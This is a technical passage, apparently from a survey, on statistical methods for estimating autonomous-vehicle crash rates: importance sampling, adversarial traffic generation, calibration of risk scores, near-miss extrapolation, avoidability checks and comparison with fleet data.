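In theory, one run could be enough to estimate the crash rate. If the tester draws whole runs from the failure distribution, f(τ) = p(τ)/P, where P is the total probability of failure, then every run crashes and has the same weight, p(τ)/f(τ) = P, so the estimate has no random error. But the tester needs P to calculate the weight, and P is the quantity the test is supposed to find. The tester therefore has to approximate the failure distribution, as Corso and colleagues do with their estimates of v(s).

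Drawing only the future from the posterior falls short of this ideal because the tested car's own reaction stays random. The car still avoids four hard cut-ins out of five, and the tester cannot choose its reaction without interfering with the software under test. If c(x) is the crash chance in case x, the variance of the estimate is:

Var = (1/n) · [Σₓ p(x)² c(x) / q(x) − P²]

The variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√c(x). In the example, this rule gives B's moderate braking 21 percent of the runs, instead of 4 percent under posterior sampling. Moderate braking accounts for only 4 percent of crashes but more than half of the variance under posterior sampling, because each of its rare crashes has a hundred times the weight of a hard cut-in crash. Most tests of 3,730 runs would contain no moderate-braking crash, and a single such crash would raise the estimate by 13 percent.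 The square-root rule spreads the weights more evenly and needs about half as many runs, even though a smaller share of them crash.

These calculations use the true crash probabilities, but a real tester has only estimates of them, usually from a simpler car that stands in for the tested one.

### A library of dangerous cut-ins

In 2019, researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University proposed building a library of critical cases with a stand-in, which they call a surrogate model. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, define the criticality of a case x as:

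V(x) = P(S | x) · P(x)

P(x) is how often case x occurs on the road, and P(S | x) is the chance that the surrogate crashes in it. Dividing V(x) by its sum over all cases gives the posterior for the surrogate.

The companion paper, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019), applies the method to cut-ins. Each case has two variables, the gap between the cars when the other vehicle crosses the lane marking and their difference in speed. The researchers sorted 414,770 recorded cut-ins into a grid of 3,420 cells and used the share of them in each cell as P(x). Their surrogate is the Intelligent Driver Model with braking limited to 4 metres per second squared. They count a gap of less than a metre as a crash.

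To find the critical cells, a program starts from 50 points and moves towards cases that are both dangerous and common. It then checks the neighbours of each critical cell it finds, and the neighbours of those neighbours. Roughly, a cell enters the library if it accounts for more than 1/3,420 of the surrogate's crashes, which is the share each cell would have if crashes were spread equally.

Most tests draw a cell from the library in proportion to its criticality. With a small probability ε, the tester instead picks one of the other cells at random. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased with these extra draws, and that without them it is unbiased only if the tested car never crashes outside the library. They also prove that the variance is zero if the tester uses only the library, nothing outside it causes a crash, and the tested car's crash chance is the same multiple of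 the surrogate's in every case. Under these conditions, the variance is zero even if the surrogate crashes three times too often in every case.

The zero-variance result assumes the chance of a crash in each case is known, but a single run shows only whether a crash happened. The result therefore applies directly only if the same case always ends the same way, as it does with the driver model in Part II. In the five-future example, the tester still needs 3,730 runs even with a perfect surrogate.

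The test ends when half the width of the confidence interval is less than a chosen fraction of the estimate. The version of this rule in Part I is the one to use, because Part II prints the variance where the standard error belongs. With Part II's formula, ordinary sampling in the example could stop after six runs.

### Changing one vehicle at critical moments

The library covers a single manoeuvre, after which the other vehicle keeps a constant speed. On a longer drive, many vehicles choose a move every second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the choices the tester has altered. Some of these products become very large. Feng and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a lower bound on the variance of P²(eᴰ − 1), where D measures how far the test's distribution is from the ideal one. D grows with the number of altered choices. If each one adds 0.1, the bound is 1.7P² for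 ten choices and 22,000P² for a hundred.

Their remedy is to alter few choices. At each step, only the principal other vehicle can depart from recorded behaviour, and only if its criticality exceeds the threshold. Its move u in state s then has the probability:

q(u | s) = ε · P(u | s) + (1 − ε) · V(u | s) / C(s)

P(u | s) is the exposure, V(u | s) is exposure times challenge, and C(s) is the sum of V over all the vehicle's moves. All other choices follow the recorded data, so their ratio is 1 and they don't affect the weight. In a run of 400 metres, the weight includes only one or two altered moves on average.

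The ordinary share ε protects against an error in the surrogate. The table applies the same formula to the five-future example and shows the number of runs needed for a 10 percent error. In the last column, the surrogate never crashes when B brakes hard, although the tested car crashes one time in ten.

| Ordinary share ε | Surrogate correct | Surrogate misses B's hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,730 | never (settles at 0.00159) |
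| 0.1 | 3,890 | 117,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,110 | 26,700 |
| 1 (ordinary traffic) | 47,700 | 47,700 |

With no ordinary share, the estimate is 24 percent too low, and the tester can't tell this from the results. A share of 0.1 removes the bias, but the test then needs more than twice as many runs as testing in ordinary traffic, because B's hard braking comes up only once in 2,000 runs and each crash it causes counts as ten. Raising the share from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1,200 runs if the surrogate is right and saves about 90,000 if it is wrong. Feng and colleagues also recommend 0.5, after trying 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in their simulation.

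A test with a few very heavy weights can also stop too early. Suppose the tester in the example uses a share of 0.1 and does not know that the surrogate is wrong. After 5,000 runs, there is a 78 percent chance that B's hard braking has not yet caused a crash. The estimated rate would then be about 0.0016 with an apparent error of 10 percent, so the tester would probably stop.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one driven by the Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-change rule and the other by a learned policy. They ran each test until the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30 percent of the estimate.

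| | Driver model | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs in the altered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |
| Miles per crash, after weighting | 513,000 | 1.54 million |

The learned policy crashed in 4.6 percent of the altered runs, but its weighted crash rate was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per run, so the average crash counted as about 3.5 millionths of a crash. The weighted rates also matched those in ordinary traffic, to within the precision of the test, for each of five crash types, such as the tested car hitting the vehicle ahead.

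Two results are harder to explain. The reduction was smaller for the first car, even though its formulas closely resemble the surrogate's, so similarity to the surrogate cannot be the only factor. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times for each value of ε, the learned policy needed between 2,270 and 9,400 runs on average, far fewer than the 23,200 in the main result. The number of runs probably varies so much because a few heavily weighted crashes strongly affect when testing stops.

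### Learning when to attack

In the 2021 method, ε is the same at every critical moment. In their 2023 paper on dense reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues train a neural network to set the probability of a hostile move in each situation. The aim is to minimise the variance of the final estimate. The network receives a reward of zero for a run without a crash, and for a crash it receives a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. Training therefore favours traffic in which the crashes that are likely on real roads come up often and have small weights.

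Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost every step of almost every drive contains no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning leaves those steps out. A state is uncritical if no move by the surrounding vehicles would change the expected outcome. The program cannot check this exactly, so it calculates the state's criticality, an upper estimate of the probability of a crash within a short time, such as the next second, and drops the states where the estimate is zero. It uses an upper estimate because one that is too low could discard steps that lead to a crash, whereas one that is too high only keeps some useless steps.

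For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, leaving out uncritical steps removed 95.7 percent of the drives completely and 99.8 percent of all steps. Feng and colleagues prove that this does not change the average training signal and cannot increase its variance. Under an assumption that is reasonable early in training, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps kept.

The tested car then needed about 91,000 drives in altered traffic to reach the 30 percent half-width, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. The raw rate was 0.0032 crashes per altered drive, and the weighted rate, which also applies to ordinary traffic, was 0.00000016. At these rates, 91,000 altered drives contain about 290 crashes, and 190 million ordinary drives contain about 30. The test in altered traffic therefore needs roughly ten times as many crashes for the same precision, because the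 crashes have unequal weights, but crashes occur 20,000 times as often.

The method also worked on longer and more complicated routes. It cut the number of tests from 1.7 million to 1,800 for 25-kilometre drives, and from 8.9 million to 3,760 in a simulation of a busy German roundabout.

A network that collects its own training data can also miss some kinds of crash, because it never learns about crashes that its own traffic does not produce. Since every crash brings a penalty, it can improve its score by avoiding the kinds that are hard to measure. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, the raw crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate came out too low. They therefore trained the network on data collected with a fixed rule, under which the principal other vehicle makes a hostile move 1 percent of the time.

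The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two empty test tracks in Michigan while a computer fed it simulated traffic. The estimates reached the 30 percent half-width after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with more than 20 million runs on each track in ordinary traffic. In these tests, the researchers replaced their data-based traffic with simplified driver models, so the crash rates apply to that traffic and not to Michigan's roads.

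### Crash rates in third-party assessments

Most of the same researchers have since proposed that independent testers use the method to assess cars before companies deploy them widely (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*). The tester needs no knowledge of the car's software. One part of the assessment resembles a driving licence test, with set situations such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing the road. The other part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate with importance sampling.

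The weights convert the results to a crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic, so the simulation has to contain realistic crashes in realistic numbers. Standard traffic models contain none because their drivers never make mistakes. In the proposal, each simulated driver therefore has a small probability of briefly overlooking something nearby, such as another vehicle or a traffic light. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set these probabilities by running the simulation, comparing the frequency of each type of crash with real statistics, and scaling each error's probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They repeat this until the frequencies match. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

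Matching the totals does not guarantee that the individual crashes are realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, kinematic and distributional biases in existing crash simulations, and proposes guiding simulated traffic with records of real crashes. Importance weights can correct the distribution of cases, but they cannot correct a simulated driver who moves in a way that no real driver would.

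The test multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000 to make crashes frequent enough to study. Liu and colleagues cap the result at 0.1 for collisions at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere, because most real crashes happen at intersections and the test would otherwise produce an unbalanced mix. The formula in the 2026 paper omits the caps and multiplies shares that already add up to 1 by 3,000. The results cannot be probabilities, so the 2025 description is the one to follow.

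Both versions report the same trial of Autoware on a simulated copy of the urban test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate, from about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing. The laps also exposed faults the researchers had not anticipated. In one, the car got stuck in a small roundabout after replanning its path around another vehicle, and Autoware's developers fixed the problem.

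This trial is a weak test of how much time importance sampling saves, because Autoware crashes so often. At one crash every 330 miles, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would contain about 30 crashes, enough for the 30 percent half-width. Driving that far at 20 miles an hour takes 500 hours. A car as safe as a human driver would need 10 million miles for the same precision, so importance sampling would be useful there.

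The comparison with human drivers is also rough. The simulation counts impacts below 5 miles an hour, many of which never enter official crash records, so the factor of 1,000 is probably somewhat too high. But the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the rate leaves out any crashes that errors in its cameras and other sensors would have caused. They also excluded laps in which the car got stuck.

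The licence-style part of the assessment, which the 2026 papers call the Behavioral Competency Test, does not estimate a crash rate. Its cases cover low, medium and high risk, with more cases at higher risk, and a car fails a situation after a single collision. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. Like CAT's 91 percent, this figure depends on the choice of cases.

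Autoware passed six of the 14 situations in 2025 and six in 2026, but not the same six. It failed the cut-in and passed the unprotected left turn in 2025, then did the reverse in 2026. For the left turn, it had no collisions in the first version's 53 cases, but collided in 2.6 percent of runs in the second version, which used 91 cases. Liu and colleagues certify a car at 95 percent confidence by assuming that a passed case rules out failures in similar cases. The left-turn results suggest that this assumption can fail, although the software may also have changed between versions.

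## Checking whether the risk scores can be trusted

With enough runs, importance weights can give a correct crash rate even when the risk score is rough. But testers often use scores without weights, such as when choosing which scenes to simulate, and the scores' errors then go uncorrected. Testers can check a score in four ways: by comparing its probabilities with observed frequencies, by testing it on real crashes and near-crashes, by comparing crashes generated with it to real ones, and by asking whether a competent driver could have avoided the generated crashes.

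### Do the probabilities match the frequencies?

If a score is calibrated, about 2 in 1,000 states with a score of 0.002 end in a collision within the horizon. To check this, a tester collects n such states and counts the crashes. The typical error in the measured crash rate is 1/√(0.002n) of the true value, so reducing it to 20 percent takes 25 crashes, or 12,500 states. The measured rate will still be off by more than 20 percent about one time in three. A 20 percent margin at 95 percent confidence takes 96 crashes, or 48,000 states.

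The states must also come from separate encounters, because snapshots taken a second apart may lead to the same crash. US drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles, so they would need 13 million miles to have 25 crashes, even if every crash started from a state with this score. Checking a single score level on the road therefore takes at least as much driving as measuring the crash rate directly, and the score was supposed to make that driving unnecessary.

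To check a risk score in a simulator, the tester draws the opponent's motion from the traffic prior, lets the planner drive, and compares the collision frequency over many runs with the score. At the 0.67 seconds per run measured for CAT, 12,500 runs take a little over two hours. The comparison tests the reaction model and the collision likelihood, but not the prior, because the simulated opponent takes its motions from the same predictor. If real drivers cut in hard twice as often as the predictor assumes, the simulated frequency will still agree with the score, and both will be too low.

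Published checks mostly concern probabilities far above 0.002. *CoSel* (2026), on cars that share sensor data, tests its risk predictions on about 6,000 frames of simulated driving. The researchers projected 15 constant-speed paths from each frame and compared the predicted risks with how often paths at each risk level hit a recorded road user. The two differed by about 7 percentage points on average. Paths with a predicted risk of 0.35 led to contact 24 percent of the time, and paths with 0.75 did so 57 percent of the time. Overestimates like these would only waste some of a tester's runs. Errors at the bottom of the scale are worse for a search. When the predictions used only the car's own sensors, 7.1 percent of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit a road user. Adding data from roadside sensors cut this to 2.9 percent, so the car's own sensors had probably missed many of the road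 users that were hit.

A score that is calibrated on one dataset can also be badly wrong on the road. *MotoSafety* (2026) presents a collision predictor for motorcycles and scooters whose probabilities closely match the collision frequencies in riding-simulator data. Collisions are presumably far more common there than in traffic. Suppose 10 percent of the simulator cases end in a collision but only 0.1 percent of similar cases on the road do. By Bayes' rule, a predicted probability of 50 percent in the simulator then corresponds to 0.9 percent on the road, even if the crashes look alike in both settings.

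### Calibration while the planner is driving

A planner that acts on its own risk estimates changes which states it gets into, so its estimates need checking while it drives. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) did this in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* for a simulated robot moving through a corridor among pedestrians. They note that research on planners that limit their own collision probability lacks such checks. Twenty times a second, they compared the planner's collision probability for the next step with whether the robot was then in contact with someone. They also distorted the error estimates given to the planner for its own position and the pedestrians' motion. The table shows the results for the most crowded scene.

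| Error estimates given to the planner | Predicted risk per step | Steps in contact | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for both | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too small for pedestrians, too large for the robot | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Too large for pedestrians, too small for the robot | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too large for both | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

Contact was between 2.5 and 130 times as frequent as predicted. Exaggerating both errors was less cautious than exaggerating only the pedestrians' error, because it halved the predicted risk and the robot drove faster. A very wide distribution lowers the predicted risk because it puts little probability in any one place. If two cars 2.2 metres wide are due to pass through exactly the same spot, a sideways error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres gives a chance of overlap close to 1, and a standard deviation of 5 metres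 gives 34 percent.

Serfling and colleagues evaluated the estimates with two standard measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for contact and 0 otherwise. The log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the planner gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. In the first row of the table, the planner's Brier score was 0.047. Predicting the average contact rate of 4.8 percent at every step, regardless of the situation, would have scored 0.046, slightly better than the planner.

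The Brier score is nearly useless for checking forecasts of rare crashes. If the true probability is always 0.002, a forecast of one third of that value has an expected Brier score only 0.1 percent worse than a forecast of 0.002. Its expected log loss is 6 percent worse. This difference is easier to detect, but doing so still takes a large sample.

### Tests on recorded crashes and near-crashes

Several studies of human driving have recorded crashes and, more often, near-crashes. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used these events to train a score that ranks moments by danger. They argue that a warning system only has to rank situations correctly, and that nobody can label each moment of a drive with its true crash probability.

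Their training data consist of pairs in which one moment is more dangerous than the other. In some pairs, both moments come from the same crash or near-crash and the later one counts as more dangerous. In others, a moment from such an event is paired with one from uneventful driving. A third kind pairs a recorded moment with an altered copy, for example one with a smaller gap. If R is the score, the model gives moment a this probability of being more dangerous than moment b:

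P(a above b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

Training adjusts R to make the known orderings as probable as possible. It also ties the score at the moment of impact to a fixed high value, so scores from different events share a scale.

The training events came from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of driving. After processing, the data yielded 180 crashes and near-crashes and 129 safe sequences. Li and colleagues then tested the score on crashes from SHRP2, a larger US study not used in training, and compared it with four older measures. GSSM learns from ordinary driving how much space vehicles usually keep and flags unusually small gaps. The Emergency Index measures how hard a driver would have to brake or swerve. The Time Advantage estimates how far apart in time two road users will pass the point where their paths meet. The two-dimensional time to collision extends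 the ordinary time to collision to sideways motion.

In the table, "safe sequences left alone" is the share of safe sequences that raise no alarm, averaged over thresholds that catch 90 to 100 percent of the dangerous ones. The warning time is the longest average warning among thresholds where at least 90 percent of alarms are correct.

| Score | 100-Car: safe sequences left alone | 100-Car: warning time | SHRP2: safe sequences left alone | SHRP2: warning time |
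|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 97% | 4.3 s | 86% | 6.0 s |
| GSSM | 83% | 3.5 s | 77% | 2.6 s |
| Emergency Index | 84% | 3.5 s | 45% | 2.1 s |
| Time Advantage | 84% | 2.9 s | 44% | 0.8 s |
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 80% | 3.3 s | 52% | 1.8 s |

The learned score did best on both datasets. But Li and colleagues made the test easier by leaving out safe sequences with braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared, since harmless firm braking is a likely cause of false alarms. The high share of dangerous sequences in the data also increased the share of alarms that were correct. On the 100-Car data, the learned score could catch 90 percent of the dangerous events with 99.4 percent of its alarms correct, or about one false alarm among the 129 safe sequences. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, as might be true in ordinary driving, the same false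 alarm rate would make about 99 percent of the alarms false.

A risk score trained only on simulated data can perform poorly on real driving. When Li and colleagues trained the score only on comparisons from MetaDrive, a simulator, it correctly rated about 20 percent of the real safe sequences as safe, compared with 97 percent after training on real comparisons. Adding simulated comparisons to the real ones helped when real events were scarce but made little difference when they were plentiful.

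A tester could run a collision estimate on the same recordings and check whether the crashes score higher than the safe drives. Since humans were driving, this would test the traffic prior and a human reaction model, but not the estimate of how a particular planner reacts.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Near misses can also give an absolute crash probability if one assumes a mathematical shape for the rare end of the distribution. *Extreme value theory* supplies such shapes. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied it to traffic recorded by autonomous vehicles at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. For each short window, they found the smallest time to collision, using the vehicles' rectangular outlines, and reversed its sign so that larger values are more dangerous. They then fitted the distribution

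G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution, σ its width and ξ the shape of its tail. Both μ and σ depend on variables such as the vehicles' relative speed and distance. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so its probability is 1 − G(0).

The extrapolated crash probability is extremely sensitive to the fitted values. For two vehicles at an intersection, the average fitted values with all the variables at zero are μ = −1.893, σ = 0.549 and ξ = −0.684. Because ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit, here −1.09, which corresponds to a time to collision of 1.09 seconds. Under these conditions, the model gives zero probability to any shorter time, and so to a crash. Raising the relative speed to 1.8, in the units of the fit, leaves the crash probability at zero, but it is 0.2 percent at 1.9 and 6 percent at 2.0. The full model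 averages over the uncertainty in the fitted values, which makes these jumps less abrupt, but a small error in the fit can still change the crash probability many times over.

Anis and colleagues fitted the model to 70 percent of the windows and tested it on the other 30 percent. They measured how often a window with a severe near miss received a higher probability than one without, which would be 50 percent of the time for a random score. This happened 89 percent of the time for pairs of vehicles between intersections and 82 percent at intersections. For vehicles approaching a kerb or median, the figures were 79 and 75 percent.

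These events were near misses, not crashes. Anis and colleagues could not match crashes to the recorded traffic because the police records for the road gave their locations too imprecisely. The model predicted too many near misses at the most severe levels and too few at the milder ones. Crashes lie beyond the most severe level tested, so the model probably overestimates them too. The recordings also come from Argoverse 2, a dataset that over-represents unusual and busy interactions, so even an accurate result would not be the crash rate for ordinary traffic on the road.

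### A ranking without an absolute risk

All three researchers behind the Miami study also co-wrote *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which questions the approach. Li, Cao and colleagues argue that near-miss measures can be used to rank situations by severity but not to estimate absolute risk. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the relationship between near misses and crashes changes with the place, the threshold and the design of the study. They also argue that extreme value theory doesn't solve the problem, because its assumptions about the tail of the distribution are strong and hard to verify.

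This argument is weaker for test generation, because a tester does not need the score to give the absolute risk. Importance weights convert the crashes found in the simulator into a crash rate, even if every score is three times too high. The accuracy of that rate depends on how well the simulated traffic reproduces the frequency of each dangerous move, which a tester can check against recordings without waiting for crashes.

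A search guided by risk scores relies on the scores ranking cases correctly, which is less certain than *Simulating the Unseen* suggests. The Emergency Index, the Time Advantage and the time to collision did much worse on the SHRP2 data than on the 100-Car data, although all three are fixed formulas. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviewed 56 sources and found no measure valid for every kind of conflict. The ordinary time to collision suits one car following another, crossing traffic needs a two-dimensional version, and the post-encroachment time is known only after the encounter. A search that ranks rear-end and crossing conflicts on one scale may therefore neglect one of them. Importance sampling would correct for this only if the neglected cases still got some of the runs.

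### Is a simulated crash realistic?

The Bayesian method starts from a model of normal driving and works out which motions are likely in a crash. CRAG, by Lu and colleagues, instead learns what crashes look like and steers simulated traffic towards them. A network compresses the relative position, heading and speeds of two colliding vehicles into five numbers, and the crashes fall into three groups: left sideswipes, right sideswipes and impacts at the front of the tested car. The program then picks a nearby vehicle and adjusts the motion predictor in 30 small steps so that the vehicle's predicted motion leads towards a crash of one of these types.

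The table gives the results of 1,000 highway simulations for each requested type. At each step, the baseline from the earlier comparison picks one vehicle and the most dangerous of its six usual motions, while every other vehicle follows its most likely motion.

| Requested crash | Any crash, baseline | Any crash, CRAG | Requested type, baseline | Requested type, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
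| Right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| Front impact | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

CRAG caused more crashes than the baseline in every case, but when front impacts were requested, it produced fewer of them. At a simulated intersection, it caused more crashes overall and more of the requested type for all three types. Between 11 and 19 percent of its runs ended in a crash, compared with 5 to 6 percent for the baseline.

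To measure realism, Lu and colleagues compared the vehicles' relative positions at impact with those in their crash data. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For left sideswipes, the divergence in lengthwise position fell from 17.4 for the baseline to 0.5 for CRAG. For front impacts, the lengthwise divergence rose from 0.1 to 0.3, while the sideways divergence fell from 15.0 to 0.3. Some of these figures are based on very few crashes, such as six in 1,000 runs.

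The crashes CRAG was trained on are synthetic, although the paper's title refers to human crash data. For the highway, Lu and colleagues took vehicles that had just changed lanes in real recordings and placed them next to vehicles recorded at other times, so that the two overlapped or nearly did. For the intersection, they ran a motion predictor until its vehicles collided. The low divergences therefore show that CRAG reproduces its training examples, but not that those examples resemble real crashes. Lu and colleagues list real accident data as a next step.

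Other researchers compare their attacks with normal driving, as in DeepMF's comparison of accelerations. This is an ambiguous test, because drivers do not behave normally in most crashes. In the five-future example, hard cut-ins and hard braking make up 1 percent of ordinary traffic but 72 percent of crashes, so a realistic set of crash scenes should look quite unlike normal driving. The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the problem plain:

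| Generator | Divergence from normal driving |
|---|---|
| Draws futures in their true shares among crashes | 3.6 |
| Produces only moderate braking by B | 3.1 |
| Produces only hard cut-ins by A | 5.3 |

By this measure, a generator that produces only moderate braking, which causes 4 percent of crashes, seems more realistic than a perfect one. A very high divergence may still indicate a problem, such as an attacker that behaves like no real driver. But a tester who minimises the divergence will get traffic in which hardly anything happens.

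It is safer to apply the comparison with normal driving only to the seconds before the dangerous move begins, and to compare the move itself with real crash records. Physical limits, such as how sharply a car can turn, apply in both phases.

### Could the tested car have avoided the crash?

A crash that no driver could have avoided is not evidence of a fault in the planner. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) check whether a crash was avoidable by rewinding the simulation by the tested car's minimum reaction time and running the scene again with a different driver. The other vehicles react to the new driver instead of repeating their earlier paths.

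The replacement driver can be one of two kinds. The first is the same planner with different settings, and a search program looks for settings that avoid the crash. If it finds any, engineers know how to change the planner. The second is an independent safe driver that always takes the action with the lowest estimated probability of a later crash. This estimate is similar to v(s), the failure probability that Corso and colleagues use, but is made for each possible action. If neither driver avoids the crash, it may still be avoidable, because the search may miss good settings and the safe driver has learned from a limited number of simulations.

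The result also depends on how far back the simulation goes. Suppose a car hits a stationary truck at 20 metres per second without braking. Braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, it would need 31 metres to stop. One second before the crash it is 20 metres away, so braking cannot prevent the collision. Two seconds before, it is 40 metres away and can stop in time. A short rewind will therefore make the crash look unavoidable even if the planner approached too fast or noticed the truck too late. Nishiyama and colleagues keep the rewind short because going further back could produce a completely different drive.

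*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method in which language models write the test scenarios, uses a simpler rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. The stopping distance leaves out reaction time, and a one-second delay at 20 metres per second would add 20 metres. Under this rule, 40 percent of the collisions were avoidable when the simulator's built-in autopilot drove the tested car, compared with 84 percent for a learned driving program. The share of avoidable collisions therefore depends on the driving program as well as the attack, as collision rates do.

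Xiao and colleagues replayed their generated collisions with the attacker's path fixed and a model of a careful driver controlling the attacked vehicle. The model avoided 88.7 percent of the collisions. They call this a lower bound on the share that some driver could have prevented, because the model can only brake, and steering would avoid some of the remaining crashes. An alternative model avoided 97.1 percent, which raises the lower bound, provided that the model's braking is physically possible. However, most careful drivers might still have had some of the crashes that a perfect driver could have prevented.

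The search itself can also take into account whether a crash is avoidable. *XMind* (2026) describes a method called FREA, which estimates the region in which the tested car can still drive safely and uses that estimate to restrict the attackers' behaviour. This avoids simulating cases in which the car cannot prevent a crash, but the result depends on how accurate the estimated region is.

Removing unavoidable crashes from the scores can change which test matters most. If half of the crashes from A's hard cut-in were unavoidable, its score would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005, the same as the scores for A's gentle cut-in and B's hard braking. A developer looking for faults needs these adjusted scores. An operator estimating the danger to passengers still needs the total collision probability for the scene, which would remain 0.00209, because passengers can be hurt in unavoidable crashes too.

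### Comparing the estimates with driverless fleets

Waymo's figures up to the end of June 2026, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles, amount to about 180 injury crashes, enough to determine the fleet's rate to within about 15 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the company simulated the same routes and weighted the simulated crashes, it could compare the predicted rate with the actual one, and an error by a factor of two would be obvious.

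The comparison would test only the total, so estimates that are too high at intersections and too low on highways could cancel out. The simulation would also need to model which crashes cause injuries and represent the various software releases that drove those miles. The definition of a crash also matters. The independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, nearly twice Waymo's own figure, presumably because it covered a different period or counted different crashes. Minor crashes are even harder to compare with those of human drivers because, according to *Simulating the Unseen*, police reports miss 30 to 40 percent of crashes that are minor or cause no injury.

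Someone with the fleet's logs could also check individual scores without waiting for 12,500 similar states, by computing the score eight seconds before each recorded crash and at a random sample of ordinary moments. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated score of s should be s/P̄ times as common before crashes as in ordinary driving, where P̄ is the average crash probability over eight seconds. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's injury rate gives a P̄ of about 4 in 100 million, so states with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury crash should appear about 2,700 times as often before injury crashes as at random moments. With 180 crashes, the check would be rough, but it would cover the whole range of scores at once and use real traffic instead of predicted traffic.
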